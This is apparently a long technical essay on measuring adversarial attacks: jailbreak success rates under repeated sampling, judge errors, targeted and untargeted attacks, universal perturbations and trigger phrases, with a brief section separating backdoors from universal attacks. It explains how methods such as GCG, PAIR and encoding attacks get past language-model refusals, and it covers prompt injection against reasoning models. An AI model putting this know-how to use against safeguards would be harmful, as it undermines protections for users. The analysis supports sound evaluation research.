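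They also checked a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, in which each method got about 50 attempts per request but each plain request got only one. When they sampled 50 answers to each plain request from Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate was 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others below 0.6.

The result shows that the comparison needed a fairer baseline, but 0.83 is a poor estimate of how often the model gives harmful help. The two studies used different judges. The temperature was also very high. On Llama 3.1 8B, Beyer and colleagues found that the success of plain requests peaked near 1.0 and then fell sharply as the text became incoherent. Some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political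 activities and found that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

An attacker can also get extra attempts by trying several versions of an attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested PAIR, an attack in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request, with three different sets of instructions for that second model. On Mistral-7B, the best set succeeded on 69% of 100 requests, but 88% of the requests succeeded with at least one of the three sets. Another attack teaches the target model a simple code and then makes the request in that code. Its best version succeeded on 81% of requests, but every request succeeded with at least one of its 36 versions.

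Maple and colleagues propose reporting two further numbers. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one version succeeds. The variant sensitivity measure is

(best rate − mean rate) / best rate.

The difference between the best version's success rate and the mean rate, divided by the best rate, is 0 if all versions work equally well and close to 1 if only one works. For the code-based attack, the best rate was 81% and the mean was 16%, which gives (81 − 16) / 81 = 0.80, so the best version's rate is a poor estimate of a typical version's.

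Union coverage has the same weakness as the any-of-K rate, because more versions also mean more attempts. With only one round of rewriting, the three sets of instructions for PAIR succeeded on 24%, 19% and 17% of requests, and at least one succeeded on 48%. If three attempts with those probabilities were independent, at least one would succeed 49% of the time. The gain may therefore come partly from different instructions suiting different requests and partly from having three attempts instead of one. Running the best set three times would help separate these two effects.

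### Odd answers, small shifts and changed settings

Comparing probabilities helps with several cases that a single output can't settle. Suppose someone tries 50 rewordings of a request, samples one answer to each, and gets one harmful answer. If the original request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer and rewording makes no difference, the search has a 39% chance of finding at least one. The harmful answer proves that the model can produce such text, and Chouldechova and colleagues accept red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, as an "existence proof" of this kind. But the answer doesn't prove that the rewording works better than the original request.

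To find out, the researcher has to sample many outputs from both prompts. Detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes about 280 outputs from each prompt, using a standard test with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% takes about 160,000 from each.

Geisler and colleagues' definition sets no minimum for such a rise, because it picks the input with the highest expected score. A rise from 1% to 1.1% saves a lone attacker only about nine attempts on average. But if a service receives a million such requests, the same rise leads to about 1,000 more harmful answers. Whether the rise counts as an attack depends on which of these risks the researcher is studying, so the researcher has to choose a minimum in advance.

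Changing the temperature falls outside the definition, under which the attacker can change only the input. Chouldechova and colleagues, however, count changes to a system's settings as jailbreak attacks. Their broader usage makes sense for someone who downloads a model and can set the temperature freely, but someone using a model through a website usually can't. If the company running the website raises the temperature and more users then get harmful answers, nobody has attacked the model. An attacker who changes the setting is attacking the configuration and needs no adversarial input.

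### Whether repetition is an attack

Repeating a plain request is the hardest case to classify, because the attacker changes neither the input nor the model. One reason to call it an attack is that the attacker needs only one harmful answer and can ignore the refusals. Chouldechova and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak also allows the attacker to leave the prompt unaltered. Goodfellow's test set attack, in which someone keeps submitting an ordinary image that the model gets wrong, is a precedent.

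Repetition can also be the best use of an attacker's resources. Beyer and colleagues give the attacker a fixed computing budget to divide between improving the prompt and sampling answers:

total cost of improvement steps + total cost of sampled answers ≤ budget.

For the five attacks studied, one improvement step took between 35 and 392 times as much computation as sampling a 256-token answer from Llama 3.1 8B. A GCG step took about 92 times as much, so skipping 50 of its 250 steps would free enough computation to sample about 4,600 answers. In its usual form, GCG samples one answer at the end, which takes less than 0.01% of its computation.

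Sampling more outputs raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same amount of computation. It also changed which model looked safer. Under GCG, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one output (success rates of 25% and 32%), but less safe with 50 outputs (73% and 65%).

Beyer and colleagues then tested the prompts from each stage of an attack separately. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced better prompts than the one it started with. Some of the success that researchers credit to searching for better prompts may therefore come from extra attempts. Even GCG mostly made the models refuse less often, and did little to make their other answers more harmful. All four models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the relative importance of searching and sampling may differ for larger models.

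The main argument against calling repetition an attack is that it doesn't change P(harmful | x), which an attack is supposed to raise under the distributional definition. Repetition also eventually succeeds against any model whose chance of a harmful answer isn't zero. If that chance is one in 10,000, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A report that repetition worked therefore reveals little about a model unless it gives the number of attempts.

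The any-of-K rate also reflects an attacker's real chance of success only if the attacker can recognise the successful answer. Someone who receives 392 sets of instructions, most of them false, may not know which to follow. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by having one classifier pick the best answer and another judge it, and the success rate fell only modestly. But both classifiers had the same kind of training, so the first was likely to pick answers that the second would pass. A person without expert knowledge might do much worse.

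Repetition is still an attack in the broad sense, because someone is deliberately trying to get an output that the owner doesn't want. The description of the attacker should include the number of attempts, along with other limits on access. Success after many attempts doesn't show that a particular wording is effective, since Beyer and colleagues also got harmful answers by repeatedly sampling plain requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same, and they recommend that anyone who reports an any-of-K rate for a new jailbreak show that it works better than repeating a plain request.

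### Judge errors

These calculations assume that the judge is always right. Let a be the true probability of success, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected one-shot rate is then

t × a + f × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%. On the first system, the judge recognises 76% of the real successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on its outputs. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it classifies 80% of the outputs correctly on both systems.

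False successes accumulate with repeated sampling just as real ones do. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its outputs as harmful, the measured rate of at least one success is 39% with 50 outputs and 98% with 392.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures such errors using human labels for 6,642 answers from attacks on four models. Four automatic judges performed close to chance on these answers. For example, on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge's AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. The AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful answer above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

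The sample makes the judges look worse than they would on all outputs. It contains only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already counted as harmful, so it lacks most of the obvious refusals. But these answers determine an attack's reported success rate. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the prompt and may sample up to 10,000 answers, had the highest measured rate but the lowest after correction for false successes.

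*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several answers that the judge counts as harmful instead of stopping at the first. If each has a 54% chance of being truly harmful and the errors are independent, three such answers give a 90% chance that at least one is. However, judges can make the same mistake repeatedly. For some kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously with one another but not with the human labels.

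Beyer and colleagues checked their results by having two people label 400 answers that StrongREJECT had judged harmful. The judge was correct on 59% of the answers from attacks with a single output, and on 54% of those from runs with many outputs where it had judged only one harmful. They estimate that removing false successes lowers GCG's any-of-50 rate on Gemma only from 73% to 70%, because most successful runs had several harmful answers. However, their corrected single-output figures don't match the stated method. Multiplying GCG's 25% on Gemma by 59% gives 15%, but they report 20%, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

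### Requiring every verdict to agree

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, propose a stricter measure called Consistency for Attack Success. A prompt counts as a success only if all k verdicts on it are "harmful". If r₁, …, r_k are the verdicts, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the measure is their product,

r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k,

which is 1 only if every verdict is 1. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is p^k. A jailbreak that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but only a 0.1% chance of ten successes. The any-of-K rate suits an attacker who needs one harmful answer, and the stricter measure suits one who needs a prompt that works every time.

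One study tested four attacks on five models, with two versions of Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. For the PAIR attack, it fell from 96% to 80%.

This drop seems to come from the judge rating the same answer inconsistently, so it doesn't show that the jailbreaks were unreliable. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, so that it always gave its most likely verdict, the drop disappeared. If they had sampled a new answer for each verdict, even a perfectly consistent judge would have given different verdicts whenever the answers differed in harmfulness.

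The paper also contradicts itself about the judge's temperature. Its introduction states that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the single-verdict success rate by up to 54 percentage points. The results section instead reports that the success rate falls by 15 to 54 points when ten verdicts have to agree, with the largest fall from 86% to 32%.

The measure itself should also produce a fall. Suppose the judge gives an answer a 60% probability of being harmful. At temperature 0 the judge always returns "harmful", so the answer passes any number of repeated checks. At temperature 1 it returns "harmful" 60% of the time, so the chance of ten such verdicts in a row is 0.6%. With a single verdict, a higher temperature can raise or lower the success rate, because an answer with a 40% probability never passes at temperature 0 but sometimes passes at temperature 1. The size of the measured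 fall is less certain, since the paper mentions a test set of ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't always remove the randomness. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at temperature 0. The outputs were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chouldechova and colleagues also saw occasional differences on their own hardware with settings that should always have picked the most likely token. A single output at temperature 0 may therefore still be one draw from a distribution.

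## Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker has chosen. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed glasses frames that researchers made to fool face recognition in both ways. A person on a watch list who wears such glasses to avoid recognition is making an untargeted attack, because any other name will do. A person who wears them to enter a colleague's account is making a targeted attack, because the camera has to return that colleague's name.

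### Definitions and losses

Carlini and Wagner define targeted and untargeted attacks for a classifier C and an original image x with the correct label C\*(x). The attacker submits an altered image x′ that is close to x.

- A targeted attack succeeds if C(x′) = t, where t is a label chosen in advance and t ≠ C\*(x).
- An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x′) ≠ C\*(x).

Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, because t is a wrong label, but the reverse doesn't hold. If a model labels a cat "lorry", an untargeted attacker has succeeded, but one who wanted "ostrich" has failed. Both definitions use the correct label for the original image, as the corrupted-instance test does.

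The two goals lead to different losses. Let J(x′, y) be the loss for label y, which is high when the model gives y a low probability. The attacker's objective is then

untargeted: maximise J(x′, C\*(x))

targeted: minimise J(x′, t).

Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step gradient method becomes targeted if the attacker computes the gradient for the target label t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) likens the untargeted attack to undoing the model's training and the targeted one to training the model on the image with the false label t. Both attacks change only the image, not the model's weights.

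Carlini and Wagner's own targeted loss uses the raw scores z instead of probabilities:

max(highest score of any label other than t − z_t, −κ).

With κ = 0, the loss reaches its minimum as soon as no other label scores higher than t. A larger κ makes the search continue until t outscores every other label by κ, so the model misclassifies the input with higher confidence.

If there are only two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal for any single input. A spammer who wants a spam message mislabelled wants it labelled as legitimate. This may explain why the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues introduces adversarial examples as samples whose classification "can be changed to an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice". Read literally, that description excludes untargeted attacks. But Vassilev and colleagues allow both kinds in the next subsection, and their list of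 notable evasion attacks includes DeepFool, which is untargeted.

### An example with three scores

Suppose a model has two input features, x₁ and x₂, and gives three labels the scores

A = 1, B = 2x₁, C = x₂.

The input starts at (0, 0), where A has a score of 1 and the others have scores of 0. Assume that A remains the correct label wherever the attacker moves the input.

If each feature may move by up to 0.6, the attacker can raise B to 1.2, which is higher than A, but can't raise C above 0.6, so no search method can reach C within this limit. If the limit is 1.1, the attacker can reach C by raising x₂ to 1.1 and leaving x₁ at 0.

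| Each feature may move by | Any wrong label | Target B | Target C | Success rate with a random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No | No | No | 0% |
| 0.6 | Yes | Yes | No | 50% |
| 1.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

With the one-step method, the two losses can move an input to different points. Raising either feature helps a rival of A, so the untargeted step with ε = 1.1 raises both and ends at (1.1, 1.1), where B wins with a score of 2.2. A step targeted at C raises x₂ but lowers x₁, because that reduces B's score. It ends at (−1.1, 1.1), where C wins with 1.1. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that the two losses are not direct inverses of each other and suggests trying both.

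### Why the rates can't be compared

Success rates for targeted and untargeted attacks can't be compared directly. Suppose one paper reports that an attack made a model mislabel 60 of 100 images, and another reports that a different attack produced the chosen label on 40 of the same images. The second attack caused at least 40 errors but may have caused as many as 100, because the model may have given the other 60 images wrong labels that the attacker didn't choose. A reader therefore can't tell which attack causes more errors. The success rates expected from random guessing also differ. A model that picks one of ten labels at random is wrong 90% of the time but gives any particular wrong label only 10% of the time. With 1,000 labels, those figures are 99.9% and 0.1%.

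In principle, an untargeted attack can't be harder than a targeted one with the same limits, because any altered image classified as the target label is also misclassified. But real search programs are imperfect, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that separate attacks targeting the incorrect labels can work better than one untargeted attack. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for trying every target and keeping the result closest to the original image.

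Researchers also disagree about which kind is "stronger", partly because the word can mean either achieving a more demanding goal or causing more errors. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) uses the second meaning and finds untargeted attacks much stronger. On a CIFAR-10 network with 84.3% accuracy, the untargeted form of Carlini and Wagner's attack lowered accuracy below 9%, while the targeted form lowered it by less than one percentage point. The targeted form must therefore have failed on most images, yet Carlini and Wagner report that it succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image they tried with a random target. The gap between the two forms probably comes from how the attack was set up, so it is weak evidence about how targeted and untargeted attacks compare.

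### How the choice of target changes the rate

Carlini and Wagner tested attacks that aimed for a random wrong label, the easiest wrong label for each image, or the hardest. The table gives the success rate for each choice of label using the one-step gradient method. They counted an attack as successful no matter how much it changed the image.

| Images | Easiest label | Random label | Hardest label |
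|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| ImageNet | 100% | 2% | 0% |

The same method on the same ImageNet model could therefore be reported as succeeding always or almost never. The ImageNet figures are slightly less clear than the others because the paper's text describes the easiest and hardest of 100 randomly chosen labels, but the column headings in the results table are "untargeted" and "least likely".

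Carlini and Wagner's own attacks succeeded 100% of the time for every choice of target, so the difficulty of different targets has to be compared by how much the image changed. On ImageNet, the average straight-line distance between the original and altered images was 0.32 for the easiest label, 0.96 for a random one and 2.22 for the hardest. A version of the attack that alters as few pixels as possible changed 48, 410 and 5,200 pixels for the same three choices. If the size of the change were limited, the success rates could differ again.

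Results for the easiest label also depend on the model's ordinary accuracy. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, as their CIFAR-10 network was, the easiest attack needs no change on 20% of images. On ImageNet they avoided this problem by using only images that the model had labelled correctly.

Finding the easiest label isn't always simple. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir prove in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) that, for a model whose scores are linear in the input, the nearest wrong label j is the one with the smallest value of

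(z_ℓ − z_j) / ‖∇z_ℓ − ∇z_j‖,

where ℓ is the current label. The top line is the gap between the two scores, and the bottom line is how fast the gap can close as the input moves. In the three-score example, B and C both start 1 point behind A, but the gap to B closes at 2 points per unit of movement and the gap to C at 1. B is therefore 0.5 away and C is 1 away. If C had a head start of 0.3, it would be the highest-scoring rival but would still be 0.7 away, farther than B.

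This matters for AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks on image models, because its targeted attacks try only the nine highest-scoring wrong labels. Melamed and colleagues instead take the top 100 labels, rank them by the formula and attack the best nine. They show two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed but their method succeeded, using targets ranked 18th and 52nd by score. In their tests on defended networks, their method fooled the model on every image that AutoAttack did and on several more, using about a fifth of the computation. Even an untargeted success rate can therefore depend on which targets the attack tried.

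The nearest label also depends on which changes are permitted. *Adversarial Ink* (2023) compares two methods of attacking handwritten digits by recording which wrong label needed the smallest change. For a 3, that label was 5 in 57% of cases with one method and 48% with the other. For a 1, the most common labels with the first method were 3 and 7, which probably require extra ink. No label stood out with the second method, since there is no obvious way to turn a 1 into another digit by removing ink.

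An easy success may also be unimportant. Serban and colleagues note that mistaking one breed of dog for another may do little harm, while mistaking a person for a bird could matter a lot. Targeting the label to which the model gives the lowest probability rules out trivial confusions, but that label isn't necessarily the most dangerous. For example, a car is probably in more danger if it mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign than if it mistakes it for a teapot.

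Some goals fall between targeted and untargeted attacks. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey, mentions attacks that push the correct label out of the model's top k guesses. An attacker can also choose a set S of labels and succeed if the model's answer is in S. In a targeted attack, S contains only t, and in an untargeted attack it contains every label except the correct one. An attacker who wants a model to mistake a dog for something else could let S be all the labels that aren't dog breeds.

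### Chosen answers and lost answers in text models

Moreno-Muñoz, Ureña-López and Martínez-Cámara describe an untargeted attack on text classifiers in *Subtle Shifts, Significant Threats* (2025). Their program finds the words that most influenced the classifier's decision and replaces them with synonyms suggested by a small language model. For example, changing "Dad, I'm scared" to "Dad, I'm terrified" changed the label. On one collection of film reviews, the F1 score of BERT, a widely used language model, fell from 92.7 to between 74.0 and 82.0, depending on which model supplied the synonyms. F1 measures, out of 100, how well a classifier finds the members of a class without including others.

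Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues define the attack success rate as the number of changed labels divided by the number of attacked texts. This is a prediction-change test, so correcting a wrong label also counts as a success. The film reviews are either positive or negative, so each has only one possible wrong label, but the attack is still untargeted because changes in either direction count as successes. Someone trying to get hateful comments past a filter needs to change labels from "hateful" to "acceptable", and neither the success rate nor the fall in F1 shows how many changes went in that direction.

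In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), Khan and P measured both kinds of attack on Laya, a family of models that read a text and choose one of several named options, such as the possible sentiments of a customer's message. A targeted attack succeeds if the model picks the option the attacker chose, and an untargeted attack succeeds if the model picks any wrong option. Khan and P counted only items that the model answered correctly before the attack.

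Targeted attacks that told the model to pick a particular option succeeded on 36.3% of items for one version of Laya, but on only 3.1% after further training that included examples of such commands. Untargeted attacks with invisible or unusual characters remained about as effective, turning 34.9% of the first version's right answers wrong and 35.3% of the second's. The attacker's goal may not be the only reason for this difference, since the attacks also used different methods. A command that made the model pick a wrong option other than the one it named would also count as a failure, even though the right answer was lost.

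The experiments also show that naming the attacker's chosen option matters more to a targeted attack than giving a command. On the original public version of Laya, a harmless remark that happened to contain the option's name moved the answer to that option on 40.4% of items, compared with 5.2% for a command that named no option.

For models that write text, the target can be a specific wrong answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI gave arithmetic problems to two early reasoning models. Each prompt contained a marked passage that the attacker controlled and the model was supposed to ignore. The attacker tried to make the model answer with 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7. An untargeted attacker would have accepted any wrong number.

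If the attacker's target is 42 and the problem is 20 + 22, then 42 is the correct answer and shouldn't count as a success. A target of the correct answer plus 1 is always wrong, but a model could also make that mistake without being attacked, so a tester needs to know how often this happens.

The main advantage of targeting a specific answer is that success is easy to check. Zaremba and colleagues found that people and an automatic grader agreed perfectly on a web-browsing task where the attacker wanted the model to output the word "COMPROMISED". People often disagreed, however, about whether an answer to a harmful request broke the rules. More reasoning time often pushed the attack success rate towards zero when the goal was clear, but with harmful requests, attackers could often find a wording for which an answer was not clearly a violation.

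### Exact strings and opening phrases

Zou, Wang and colleagues used two kinds of target in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced the GCG attack. The first was a set of 500 harmful strings, and an attack succeeded only if the model produced the exact string. The second was a set of 500 harmful instructions, and an attack succeeded if the model made any attempt to comply. An exact match can be checked by comparing two texts, but deciding whether a response is an attempt to comply may need human judgement.

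A gradient search needs a definite text to aim at, even when many responses would count. For the harmful instructions, Zou and colleagues therefore made the program search for a prompt that would make the model begin with a fixed phrase of agreement. If the tokens of that phrase are t₁, t₂, …, t_n, the loss is

J = −log P(t₁ | x′) − log P(t₂ | x′, t₁) − … − log P(t_n | x′, t₁, …, t_{n−1}).

This is the targeted loss for a classifier, with a string in place of a label. The program has to make every token likely, because a ten-token phrase has a probability of only 35% even if each token has a probability of 90%. The opening phrase is only a stand-in for compliance, because a model can produce it and then continue harmlessly, as in Geisler and colleagues' example.

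### Whether a jailbreak is targeted

A jailbreak for a stated request is targeted in content but usually not in wording. The attacker decides in advance what kind of help counts as success, and almost all possible texts would fail, including most false or useless ones. However, thousands of differently worded answers could give the same help.

A jailbreak looks like an untargeted attack on the refusal when the judge only searches for refusal phrases, because any output without one counts as a success. That description doesn't fit stricter judges, which require the output to give specific, convincing help. The translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested, for example, was very good at avoiding refusal phrases but very poor at getting such help.

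The set S can also cover more than one request. A tester who wants a model to break any of its rules, on any subject, has a target only at the level of "a forbidden output". The NIST glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack intended to get around restrictions on outputs. This definition doesn't require a particular result, so it doesn't settle whether a jailbreak is targeted. An attack that only makes a chatbot worse at arithmetic is untargeted at every level, and it is not a jailbreak unless the safeguards were meant to prevent arithmetic errors.

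### Other meanings of "targeted"

In older security papers, "targeted" often describes the choice of input. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) calls an attack targeted if the attacker wants to get one specific spam email past a filter, and indiscriminate if any spam email will do. The modern term usually refers to an output the attacker chooses, and *Security Matters* identifies the mix-up between these two meanings as the central confusion.

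Biggio and Roli avoid the problem by using two terms. "Attack specificity" is whether the attacker is targeting particular samples or users, and "error specificity" is whether the attacker wants a particular wrong label. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) had introduced the second term because "misclassification" is ambiguous when there are more than two labels. The two choices are independent, as in the example of a face-recognition camera at an office door.

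| | Any wrong name | One chosen wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| One particular person | A banned visitor avoids recognition | An intruder passes as the manager |
| Everyone | The camera misidentifies all visitors | The camera takes every visitor for the manager |

Poisoning is usually called targeted when the attacker chooses which samples to affect. Vassilev and colleagues define it as poisoning that changes the model's prediction on a small number of chosen samples. Mahloujifar and colleagues study an attacker who knows in advance which test input matters and replaces some of the m training examples with other correctly labelled ones. They prove that replacing roughly √m examples (1,000 out of a million), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, can raise the chance of an error on that input from a small value to almost 1. This attack targets a particular input, but its error is untargeted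 because any wrong label is enough. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, lists the choice of input and the choice of error in separate columns.

"Targeted" can also refer to the system under attack. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) calls an attack targeted if it is aimed at a specific algorithm or model design, and indiscriminate if it is aimed at any machine-learning system. In this sense, an attack built for one bank's fraud detector is targeted even if the attacker would be satisfied with any mistake by the detector.

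## Universal attacks

In a universal attack, the attacker fixes one change in advance, and it has to work on most inputs. This differs from an ordinary attack, where the attacker sees each input before choosing a change for it. For example, someone who wants an office camera to identify every visitor as the manager could design a different pair of printed glasses for each visitor. The attack would be universal if they instead used a single pair that worked on nearly everybody.

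The difference is the order of two choices:

- Ordinary: for most inputs x, there is a change v that works on x.
- Universal: there is a change v that works on most inputs x.

An attack's success rate can depend on whether the attacker picks a version for each request or has to choose one in advance, even when everything else stays the same. For the code-based attack that Maple and colleagues tested, the success rate is 100% when the attacker picks a version for each request and at most 81% when the version is fixed in advance.

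### One perturbation for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, defined the idea for image classifiers. They look for one perturbation v that meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ

Pr(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here x is a random natural image and k(x) is the model's label for it. The number ξ limits the size of the perturbation, and 1 − δ is the minimum share of images whose labels it must change. If δ is 0.2, that share is 80%.

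The definition doesn't fix ξ or δ, so a perturbation can be universal for some values and not for others. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes "(δ,η)-universal", in its own notation, as a more exact name because it includes the parameters on which the result depends.

The second condition uses the prediction-change test, so a prediction that goes from wrong to right also counts. If a network classifies 75 of 100 images correctly and v changes 80 of its predictions, up to 25 of those changes may be on images it already misclassified, so v has made at least 55 correct predictions wrong.

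Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 training images to build one perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks, with a limit of 10 brightness steps out of 255. They then added each perturbation to 50,000 other images. This changed more than 93% of the labels for two of the networks and between 78% and 84% for the other four. They describe the change as almost imperceptible, although the 2021 survey notes that people can often just make out a distortion of this size.

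The attack had no target label, but most of the altered images received one of a few "dominant" labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels cover large regions of the space of images. They retrained one network on images that contained such perturbations. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network still changed 76.2% of labels, compared with 93.7% before retraining.

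### Testing on new inputs

The 50,000 images are a fair test because the program did not use them to build the perturbations. The program goes through a set of images and adjusts the perturbation whenever the perturbation fails on one, so the result might work only on those images.

The same problem arises when an attacker simply tries many candidate changes. Suppose each of 1,000 candidates has a 10% chance of flipping the label of any given image. If the attacker tests them all on ten images, there is about an 80% chance that at least one candidate flips five or more. That candidate would still flip only about 10% of new images.

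Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found little loss of this kind. Their GoogLeNet perturbation changed the labels of 80.8% of the images used to build it and 78.9% of new images. Even a perturbation built from 500 images, fewer than one for each ImageNet label, changed the labels of more than 30% of new images.

### Trigger phrases

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, extended the idea to text. A universal trigger is a short sequence of words or characters that an attacker can attach to any input. Let t be the trigger, x a random text and y the output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the t that minimises

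E[J(t + x, y)],

where t + x is the trigger followed by the text, and J is the loss for y. This is a targeted attack, unlike the one on images. Wallace and colleagues point out that it needs no access to the model at the time of use, and that the attacker can pass the trigger on to people who couldn't have built it.

In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues tested triggers on models that classify whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They built the triggers on one part of the data and measured their effect on another. On pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, adding a single word to the second sentence lowered accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. On pairs where the sentences contradicted each other, the best triggers lowered average accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Anyone who calls a trigger universal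 therefore has to say which kind of input it covers.

One of the most effective words was "nobody", which made one model label 99.43% of the first kind of pair as contradictions. Putting "nobody" in front of "a man is outdoors" makes the sentence ungrammatical, but a reader might take it as a denial, in which case the model's new label would be right. But a change of meaning can't explain the whole result, because adding "championship" also lowered accuracy to below 1%.

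Wallace and colleagues barred opinion words from their attack on film-review classifiers, but three words with no obvious opinion still lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) allowed opinion words, and adding "bad bad bad" lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 37.8%. A person who saw those words before a favourable review might also call the whole text negative, so the classifier may not be wrong in all of these cases. The scores also come from the development set, the part of the data on which Wallace and colleagues built their own triggers, so they may overstate how well triggers found by search work on new reviews.

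Some triggers that researchers call universal work on less than half of inputs. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that answer a question by picking a phrase from a paragraph. One trigger made a model give the attackers' chosen name for 48.3% of "who" questions, which is a high rate for an attack that fixes its answer in advance.

### One change against three models

Suppose an attacker has one fixed change and tries it on four inputs and three models.

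| Input | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works | Works | Fails |
| 2 | Works | Fails | Fails |
| 3 | Works | Fails | Fails |
| 4 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Success rate | 75% | 25% | 0% |

Each column shows how universal the change is on one model. On model A, it succeeds on three of the four inputs, so it meets the definition there if the required share is 75% or less. Each row shows whether a success on one model carries over to another. Only one of the three successes on A carries over to B and none to C, so the change transfers poorly. A real test would need many more inputs, because three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

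Some researchers use "universal" for success across models as well as across inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call perturbations that also work on other networks "doubly universal". Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) use the word to mean success across models in the title *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They built triggers with GCG, the gradient search for suffixes, and studied 13 models with public weights.

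Their results follow the same pattern as the table. On models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers, most of the triggers also worked on new harmful requests. But the triggers didn't consistently work on other models, even ones from the same family. They were therefore often universal in the older sense, across inputs, but not in the title's sense, across models.

Meade and colleagues measure a trigger's effect as the success rate of requests with the trigger minus the success rate without it. Without a trigger, 35% of the requests in one collection succeeded against Vicuna-7B. Meade and colleagues count any negative difference as zero, which hides cases where a trigger makes a model refuse more often.

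### Universal changes and backdoors

A backdoor trigger, like the pattern used in a universal attack, is fixed and changes a model's output on many inputs, so the two can look identical to someone who sees only the inputs. But an attacker who plants a backdoor changes the model first and can then use almost any pattern, while an attacker using a universal attack has to find a pattern that already works on the unmodified model.

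One way to tell a backdoor trigger from a universal perturbation is to try the pattern on a clean model that was trained the same way but without the tampering. Suppose a sticker causes errors on 95% of images with the suspect model and on 60% with the clean one. The sticker is then a fairly universal attack even without the tampering, which accounts for only the other 35 points. *BackWeak* (2025), a paper on backdoors, examines how far its own triggers and those from earlier work act as adversarial perturbations.

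### What a universal jailbreak keeps fixed

In work on chatbots, the inputs are harmful requests, and a universal jailbreak has to make the model help with many of them. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) stays close to the older definition and gives the example of a suffix that works on any harmful question the model would normally refuse. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes universal triggers as reusable "master keys", which may also be images or sounds.

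Other researchers use the term for a reusable method, which may let the attacker adapt the wording to each request. This can make the definition too broad, because almost every successful attack would be universal if a fixed procedure were enough. The one-step gradient method, for example, would count even though it computes a new perturbation for each image. A definition therefore has to state what stays the same: the exact words, a template with a space for the request, or instructions that a person follows.

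In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. They tested models for FAR.AI, a research organisation, in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The jailbreak is a combination of techniques with every setting fixed in advance, and they exclude attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

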